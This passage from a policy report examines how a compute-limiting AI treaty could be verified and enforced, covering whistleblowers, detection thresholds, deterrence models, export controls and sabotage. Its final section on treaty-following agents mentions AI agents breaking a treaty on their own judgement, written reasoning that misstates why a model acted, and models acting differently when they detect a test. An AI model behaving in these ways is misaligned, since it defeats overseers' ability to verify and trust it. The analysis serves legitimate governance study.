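If the government confines the secret to 50 carefully chosen people, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one does is only 5 per cent. The calculation assumes that people decide independently, which overstates the verifier's chances, because a credible threat of punishment would discourage all of them at once.

Many employees would not know that they had seen a violation. An engineer may know that her team used 4,000 chips in March without knowing that the government declared only 1,000. Baker and colleagues therefore propose letting employees read the declarations relevant to their work. An employee would read them on a computer in a guarded room, watched by one representative of the prover and one of the verifier, neither of whom could see the screen. The prover wouldn't find out which passages she had read or questioned,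 and the verifier wouldn't learn the company's secrets.

Ordinary encrypted messages are too risky for someone whose computer or home the state may be watching. Baker and colleagues propose that the treaty require each prover to regularly send relevant employees to a building that the verifier guards. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so a long conversation would not give anyone away. The two sides would agree in advance on which questions the verifier may ask. If the prover sent impostors or left people out, the visitors could report that too. A company like TSMC has around 100,000 employees, and sending them all would be impractical, so the verifier would have to choose the most relevant ones.

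Financial rewards can encourage people to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices financial markets, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties that result from their information. Three whistleblowers shared \$83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' funds at the bank Merrill Lynch, which settled the case for \$415 million in 2016, according to Wasil and colleagues. A compute treaty might not produce any fines to share, so the parties would probably need to set up a fund for rewards. Rewards also encourage false accusations, but paying only after independent confirmation would reduce this problem.

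Protecting whistleblowers from their own government is much harder. An SEC informant has the support of a government agency, whereas someone who reports their own state to a foreign verifier may be prosecuted for espionage. The treaty could require each party to make such reports legal, but a government that is already breaking the treaty may ignore this requirement too. Baker and colleagues suggest offering asylum, which protects whistleblowers who leave but not necessarily relatives who stay behind.

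The history of arms control gives some reason to expect insiders to expose secret programs, but not much. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Soviet research institute, defected to Britain and described a huge secret biological weapons program, which the Soviet Union had expanded after signing the 1972 treaty banning such weapons. Tens of thousands of people worked in the program, yet it took well over a decade for a senior insider to expose it. In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, an Israeli nuclear technician, told a British newspaper about his country's secret weapons work. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. Israel hadn't joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, so he was not reporting a treaty violation, but his punishment would deter anyone in a similar position. Both men talked only after leaving their countries, which supports the case for giving employees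 a protected way to report violations in their own country.

### Interviews

Interviews may expose a violation even if nobody wants to report it. The verifier could question members of the same team separately about who worked on which project and when, then look for contradictions. People misremember dates and project names, so a few contradictions prove little, and members of a small, well-rehearsed group could keep their stories consistent. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

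The verifier could also interview people with rare skills, such as the hardware security specialists a state would probably need to defeat hardware protections. One academic told Baker and colleagues that the United States has only 100 to 200 researchers in this field, including graduate students. A verifier could plausibly identify most of them and offer each an interview.

AI may weaken all the personnel-based methods by doing work that now takes hundreds of engineers. Baker and colleagues expect some people to remain involved, including managers and the staff who build and maintain data centers. They also suggest requiring developers to train AI systems that do engineering work to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A government could remove this behaviour, but the people who removed it would know about the violation.

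### Smaller sites and a lower threshold

A state could also use distributed training to divide a forbidden run among several sites, with perhaps 5,000 chips each, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Four sites with 2,500 chips each would draw just under 4 megawatts apiece, well below the level at which satellites can reliably detect them.

A cheater who splits a project across several sites must provide staff, equipment and network connections for each, and the discovery of one may lead investigators to the others. Suppose a single large site has a 90 per cent chance of discovery and each of four small ones has a 20 per cent chance. The chance of finding at least one small site is then $1-0.8^4$, or 59 per cent. With ten sites and a 5 per cent chance for each, it falls to 40 per cent. Splitting up a project therefore helps the cheater only if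 each site becomes much harder to find.

The treaty's FLOP threshold largely determines how small a forbidden project can be. *How to Catch a GPU* compares proposed limits from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ FLOP. The next table shows what a secret 100-day run at each threshold would need, assuming H100s at 40 per cent of their peak speed and 1.5 kilowatts per chip.

| Threshold | Chips | Continuous demand |
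|---|---|---|
| $10^{27}$ FLOP | 290,000 | 430 MW |
| $10^{26}$ FLOP | 29,000 | 43 MW |
| $10^{25}$ FLOP | 2,900 | 4.3 MW |
| $10^{24}$ FLOP | 290 | 0.4 MW |

Satellites could fairly easily detect violations of a ban on training runs above $10^{27}$ FLOP. If the threshold were $10^{25}$, a cheater could exceed it in a single building with existing training methods and still stay below the 10-megawatt limit. At a threshold of $10^{24}$, the data center would use about as much power as 400 homes, so the verifier would have to depend on chip records and informants.

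As algorithms improve, a treaty must either permit more capable models or detect smaller secret training runs. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a model that takes $10^{26}$ FLOP to train now will take about $10^{25}$ in two years. A treaty that kept its threshold at $10^{26}$ would then permit a model it was written to prevent. Lowering the threshold to $10^{25}$ would keep the model illegal, but a secret run could then use about 4 megawatts instead of 43. *How to Catch a GPU* therefore predicts that the search for hidden data centers will fail before the monitoring of known ones does.

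More efficient chips make even a fixed threshold harder to enforce. Epoch AI projects that by the third quarter of 2028 the Omaha site will have the capacity of 904,000 H100s on 395 megawatts, or 0.44 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At that efficiency, the $10^{26}$ FLOP run in the table would need about 16 megawatts instead of 43. But the cheater would first have to obtain the new chips secretly, so tracking chips from the factory would still be worthwhile even if satellites could no longer find the buildings.

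## Why would a state join, and what happens when it breaks the rules?

Software logs, network taps and inspectors mostly produce evidence. Unless the machines themselves block a forbidden job, a state that breaks a compute treaty suffers only if other states respond. Governments will also consider this response before they sign, because it determines whether their rivals are likely to keep the rules.

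### When does cheating pay?

Cankaya uses the deterrence condition $p\times C>G$, under which a state follows the rules if the chance of detection ($p$) times the loss from being caught ($C$) exceeds the gain from cheating ($G$). Detection alone does the cheater little harm, so $p$ should be the chance that others both detect the violation and act on it.

Suppose a secret training run is worth \$10 billion to a state, the penalties would cost it \$30 billion, and the chance of detection is 50 per cent. If detection always leads to penalties, the expected penalty is \$15 billion, so the state would not cheat. But if the other parties are willing to impose the penalties in only 60 per cent of the cases they detect, the probability of being penalized, $p$, falls to 0.3 and the expected penalty to \$9 billion. The state would then cheat, even though the chance of detection is still 50 per cent.

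A fast response can make up for some of this weakness. The formula assumes that the cheater keeps the gain even if it is caught. If the other parties can stop the run before it finishes, the cheater gets the \$10 billion only in the 70 per cent of cases where nobody acts. Its expected gain is then \$7 billion, less than the expected penalty of \$9 billion, so the treaty deters cheating.

The condition would fail if the secret model gave its owner a decisive lead in AI. If that lead were a lasting military and economic advantage worth \$1 trillion, a 30 per cent chance of punishment would deter the state only if the punishment cost more than \$3.3 trillion. The lead would also reduce $C$, because a state with a much better model than anyone else's might be able to withstand sanctions or threaten the states imposing them.

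Aarne and Petrie analyse this situation with a simple game between two powers. They wrote it for agreements based on chip-level controls, but the arithmetic is the same for any method of detection. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each power. Once one cheats and the other finds out, both race for AI dominance. Winning is worth $W$, while losing or a catastrophe that harms both sides is worth 0. If $d$ is the chance of catastrophe and $q$ is the first cheater's chance of winning a race that avoids one, cheating doesn't pay as long as

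$$W\times(1-d)\times q<1.$$

Aarne and Petrie set the value of winning at 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent. They base the second figure partly on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5 per cent. With these values, cheating is worthwhile only if the cheater has more than a 74 per cent chance of winning. Quick detection keeps that chance near 50 per cent, because the rival can start racing almost at once. But if winning is worth 2, the threshold drops to 56 per cent, and even a modest head start can make cheating worthwhile.

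These inputs are guesses, and the model probably makes the agreement look too stable. It treats defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe, although most governments would prefer defeat to catastrophe. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that correcting this could make cheating more attractive in the model.

The model also bears on whether the software should report violations or block them. If it only reports them, a cheater's rivals can respond quickly with their own unrestricted chips, but the agreement can also collapse suddenly, with every party redirecting its data centers to previously forbidden work. Blocking prevents this, but a state that finds a way around the block gets a bigger advantage because its rivals' chips are still restricted.

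### What a state gets for joining

A state would join mainly because a rival accepts the same limits. In the model above, each power does best by keeping the agreement as long as the other does too. Each therefore needs good evidence that the other is complying, which both would have if they adopted audited software.

This inducement is weakest for the country in the lead. With an 80 per cent chance of winning the race, the leader would value racing at $1.5\times0.9\times0.8=1.08$, slightly more than the agreement. If it put the chance of catastrophe at 20 per cent, racing would be worth 0.96 and it would rather sign. The country that is behind could also offer concessions, which in this example would have to raise the agreement's value to the leader by just over 8 per cent. Aarne and Petrie don't specify the concessions, and the leader would have to believe that they would last.

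States that are not in the race need other reasons to join. They want chips, rented computing power and customers, and the states that control these can attach conditions. Baker and colleagues argue that if the United States could verify how buyers used exported chips, it could replace some of its country-wide bans with narrower rules. American companies would earn more, and harmless users in restricted countries would get chips. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article on international law that proposes AI agents bound by treaties, suggests that "middle powers" could similarly set conditions on access to their markets, admitting only AI agents that meet certain standards.

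The leading states could also promise a share of AI's future benefits to states that accept limits now. But the article points out that a state that is behind has reason to fear the leader will break its promise once the gap in power is so large that nobody could force it to share. Benefits that arrive while the limits are in force, such as yearly allotments of computing power, would be more believable than a share of profits in 2040.

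### The Validated End-User program

The United States has tried offering access to chips in exchange for compliance measures. Its export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), started the Validated End-User program in 2007 to let approved foreign companies import controlled goods without a separate license for each shipment. In autumn 2024, it extended the program to data centers, except those in China and other countries under arms embargoes (Giegling, Crosby and López-Casero, *New Data Center Validated End User Authorization*, 2024).

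To be approved, an operator had to submit a customer list and a detailed cybersecurity plan, according to Capacity Media's *What is the impact of export control regulations on US data centres?* After approval, it had to guard the site around the clock, send BIS periodic reports and accept inspections. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* (2024) adds that the host country had to give the US government assurances.

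The reward for approval grew in January 2025, when the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule set quotas on the computing power that most countries could import. An approved company from one of these countries could import more than six times its country's ordinary quota, according to Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025). But the Trump administration announced that May that it would not enforce the rule, and without a quota companies had much less to gain from approval.

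A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed the data center program along with the rest of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The new rule depends largely on who uses the chips. Exporters need a licence to supply any data center anywhere that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parents in China and certain other countries. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A training run of $10^{25}$ FLOP would take just over a year on that many chips.

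Approval of particular users survives only in the rules for shipping advanced chips to the United Arab Emirates. Most of these shipments need a licence, but not if the recipient and all the end users are on an approved list, as Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains.

A voluntary scheme for audited software could borrow several features of these rules. A group of chip-supplying countries might offer to sell without individual licences to any data center that ran the agreed software, reported regularly and admitted inspectors. BIS has not proposed this combination. Under the November rule, if a data center can't or won't supply enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of the restricted use. A software agreement could likewise treat missing attestations as grounds for stopping deliveries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access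 to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data center may also need new authorization under the rule if it begins using already installed chips for restricted customers.

The program is a poor model in one respect, because the United States alone decided who qualified and for how long. BIS's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025) withdrew, from the end of 2025, the approved status that Chinese subsidiaries of Samsung, SK hynix and Intel had held under the older, general part of the program. A government that expects to lose its access whatever it does has little reason to accept foreign auditors. The suppliers would therefore have to give up some freedom, for example by promising to end deliveries only after a joint body had found a breach. Because the data center program excluded China, it also provides no evidence on whether such a bargain could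 attract a rival.

### A promise without consequences

President Trump and the heads of six American technology companies signed a one-page White House accord on 29 September 2026. Its commitments carry neither a reward nor a penalty. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the accord describes four layers of control: measures to monitor models and stop them from hacking, an internal team that checks these measures, an independent outside auditor, and a committee of the company's board.

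Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, by a former negotiator of binding security agreements with companies, judges the accord by the legal test for those agreements. The US committee that reviews foreign investments must make sure that its agreements are effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The accord says that the signatories "believe each company should implement" the controls, a statement of belief that nobody could show to be false. The word "will" appears only in a promise to meet regularly and set standards.

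The outside auditor is the most promising element for verification, but the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. Two companies could therefore pass quite different tests. The accord also sets no limit on compute that an auditor could check, and a company that drops out loses only some reputation. Crowell & Moring report that the accord leaves legislation for later, with only a statement that turning the steps into law may make sense "over time".

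A country that adopted audited software simply by announcing it would be in a similar position. It could strengthen its promise without a treaty by publishing which data centers the software covers, naming outside auditors and passing a law that punishes operators who remove the software. Other governments would then at least notice if the country changed its mind, and its own courts could act against companies that broke the law, though the government could still repeal it.

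### Responding to unclear evidence

Most findings will not prove a violation, but if the parties waited for proof before responding, a cheater would have months to finish the prohibited work. Baker and colleagues list increasingly severe responses, which the parties could agree on in advance.

Suppose a data center with 10,000 chips has used 8 per cent more electricity in a year than its declared jobs seem to need, roughly what a hidden run of $10^{25}$ FLOP would add. The parties could proceed in four steps:

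1. A technical query. Experts from both sides ask the operator for an explanation, such as a hot summer or a faulty meter. Arms-control agreements have used permanent consultative commissions for this purpose, and their task is to keep the agreement working, not to assign blame.
2. More disclosure. The verifier re-runs a larger sample of jobs and interviews more employees. Tests that normally report only "pass" or "fail" may report more detail.
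3. An inspection. Inspectors visit the site, count the chips and compare the logs with other records. If nothing else resolves the matter, they may read the code itself, which would expose the company's secrets.
4. A political decision. The governments decide whether the evidence justifies a penalty, and how large it should be.

The second and third steps are expensive and unpleasant for the operator, which Baker and colleagues see as an advantage because operators will keep better records if careless ones bring in investigators. But these steps largely depend on the suspected state's cooperation, so the treaty should treat a refusal as a reason to move to the next step.

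Each step also needs a deadline. The largest operators could finish a run of $10^{25}$ FLOP in three days, before a commission had agreed on its query. In an extreme case, the verifier could demand that the operator switch off some or all of the chips during the investigation. Baker and colleagues warn that this would have a high economic cost. At a rental price of \$2 an hour per chip, which they use in another calculation, stopping 100,000 chips for ten days would cost \$48 million. This is only about 1 per cent of the price of the cluster, but the operator's customers might lose far more. A fund that compensated innocent operators would make such pauses easier to accept.

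A clever violator might never do anything that justified a full penalty. Suppose five incidents in a year each have a 30 per cent chance of being violations. Few governments would act on any one of them. But if the incidents are independent, the chance that all five are innocent is only $0.7^5$, or 17 per cent. Baker and colleagues suggest deterring this strategy with partial penalties, or with penalties imposed with some probability. Investigators would first have to check that the incidents are independent, because one badly calibrated meter could have caused all five.

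### Penalties and whom they would hurt

International law gives states some ways to respond to a violation on their own. *Treaty-Following AI* distinguishes unfriendly but lawful acts, such as breaking off diplomatic relations, from countermeasures, which would be illegal if the other state had not broken its obligations first. Countermeasures include suspending treaty duties and imposing sanctions that would normally violate a trade agreement. States may prefer these responses to referring violations to the UN Security Council, as in the nuclear model, because the United States and China can each veto the council's decisions.

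| Response | Against a state that imports its chips | Against a major power with its own chips |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of chips and cloud services | Serious within a few years, as installed chips become outdated | Limited, and it encourages domestic production |
| Trade and financial sanctions | Often severe | Costly for both sides, so allies may refuse to join |
| Suspension of reciprocal duties | Weak, unless its neighbours can build similar models | Believable, but it ends the restraint that the treaty was for |
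| Sabotage | Possible if the site is known | Risks retaliation and war |

Loss of access is the natural counterpart to the inducements, but it takes effect slowly because the violator keeps the chips it already has and may be able to rent others. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Chinese companies that the United States had stopped from buying its best chips could still rent time on them in Southeast Asia. The November rule came about three years after BIS had first restricted exports to third countries on behalf of Chinese companies. The rule is also a warning to other governments. According to The Vanguard USA, the Commerce Department could respond to countries that tolerate evasion by imposing import restrictions or by adding companies to its Entity List, which restricts exports to those companies.

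Further export controls are a weak threat against China because the United States already applies so many. China also orders few of the chips it may still buy, so banning those sales would have little effect. The threat would be stronger if a treaty first restored some of the trade, because China would then have something to lose. But American opponents would say that the treaty was arming a rival.

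The United States looks safer from such penalties, though it depends on TSMC's factories in Taiwan and ASML's machines from the Netherlands. These two suppliers could in theory punish an American violation more effectively than China could, but Taiwan relies on American military support and would be very unlikely to cut off chip supplies over a disputed training run.

That leaves suspension of reciprocal duties as the most credible response between the two leading powers. Neither needs an ally's help or the Security Council's permission to do it, and each would want to protect itself anyway. But suspending every duty turns one violation into an unrestricted race, so a treaty could provide for smaller steps. If one party exceeded a cap of $10^{25}$ FLOP with a run three times that size, the other might gain the right to one run as large as the violator's, with the cap still in force for all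 other runs. This would cancel part of the advantage without ending the agreement, provided the violation was discovered before the lead became decisive.

An agreement could also recover from a violation. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a state caught cheating could temporarily accept more transparency and more intrusive inspections. Finding one secret data center would lead other states to suspect more, so the extra inspections would have to cover much more than that site.

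### Threats of sabotage

In 2025 the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher form of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy*. They called it "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state made an aggressive bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run, and could eventually bomb the data centers. The CAIS Action Fund, an American advocacy group, similarly recommends that the United States develop offensive cyber capabilities and better intelligence on foreign AI projects to deter "high-risk AI development programs".

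Unlike sanctions, which penalize a state after it cheats, sabotage removes the gain from cheating, so it might deter a state even when that gain is enormous.

The analogy with nuclear weapons is weak, however. Nuclear retaliation follows an attack that everyone can see, whereas sabotage would have to come before the dangerous model was finished, based on uncertain intelligence. David Abecassis of MIRI, a co-author of the draft treaty with the $10^{24}$ FLOP limit, objected that the proposal's trigger is too vague and might come too late. Hendrycks and his co-authors worry about AI that improves itself with little human help, and outsiders may not be able to tell when a company has reached that point. Other critics doubt that a state would really attack a nuclear-armed rival's data centers. The rival could disperse its chips, move them underground or keep copies of its weights elsewhere, and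 a cyberattack that failed once might not work a second time.

Threats of sabotage could also undermine verification. A register of data centers, with their power supplies and network connections, could serve as a list of targets. A state that feared an attack would have a strong reason to leave its most important sites off the register or refuse inspectors. But reliable verification would make a mistaken attack less likely, because a worried government could check its suspicions first. A treaty might also forbid attacks on declared data centers whose reports meet its requirements. That would give states a reason to declare their sites, although the ban would have to hold in a serious crisis.

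### AI agents that refuse to break the treaty

*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states use AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) that follow instructions unless doing so would violate a designated treaty. If these agents did most of the work of running a data center, they could refuse to start a forbidden training run, and nobody would have to punish the state afterwards.

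In the simplest version, an agent that receives an instruction first looks for treaty provisions that might apply. It interprets them, consulting the rulings of the treaty's arbitration body if there is one, and estimates the likelihood of a breach. If the risk is higher than the treaty allows, the agent refuses or suggests a lawful alternative. It would have to rely on quick judgement for routine tasks, because a full legal analysis of every action would take too much computing power.

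The proposal addresses a real danger from AI agents that are loyal to their government but indifferent to law. Such an agent has no conscience and no career to protect, and is less likely than a human official to leak a secret. It might even break the treaty without orders if it judged that this would benefit the government. Other states could not easily tell whether the government had wanted the violation, and would probably assume it had.

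Current models are not reliable enough for the task. AI-written submissions to a leading international law competition in 2025 received average to superior scores, but the judges found their legal analysis weak. Models can also describe the correct method of interpretation without having used it, so an agent's written reasoning doesn't prove why it acted. Some models behave differently when they detect a test, which is a particular problem for a verifier that can only examine samples.

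Even a perfect treaty-following agent would restrain a state only where the state used it. A government could send forbidden orders to another department's agents, to a private company or to human engineers. It could also show inspectors one set of instructions and run the agent with another. *Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges the problem of verifying that both parties' agents keep running with the agreed instructions. Attestation and re-execution could help at declared data centers, but they would have the same weaknesses as when they check a training run. A hidden data center could run an agent never trained to follow the treaty.
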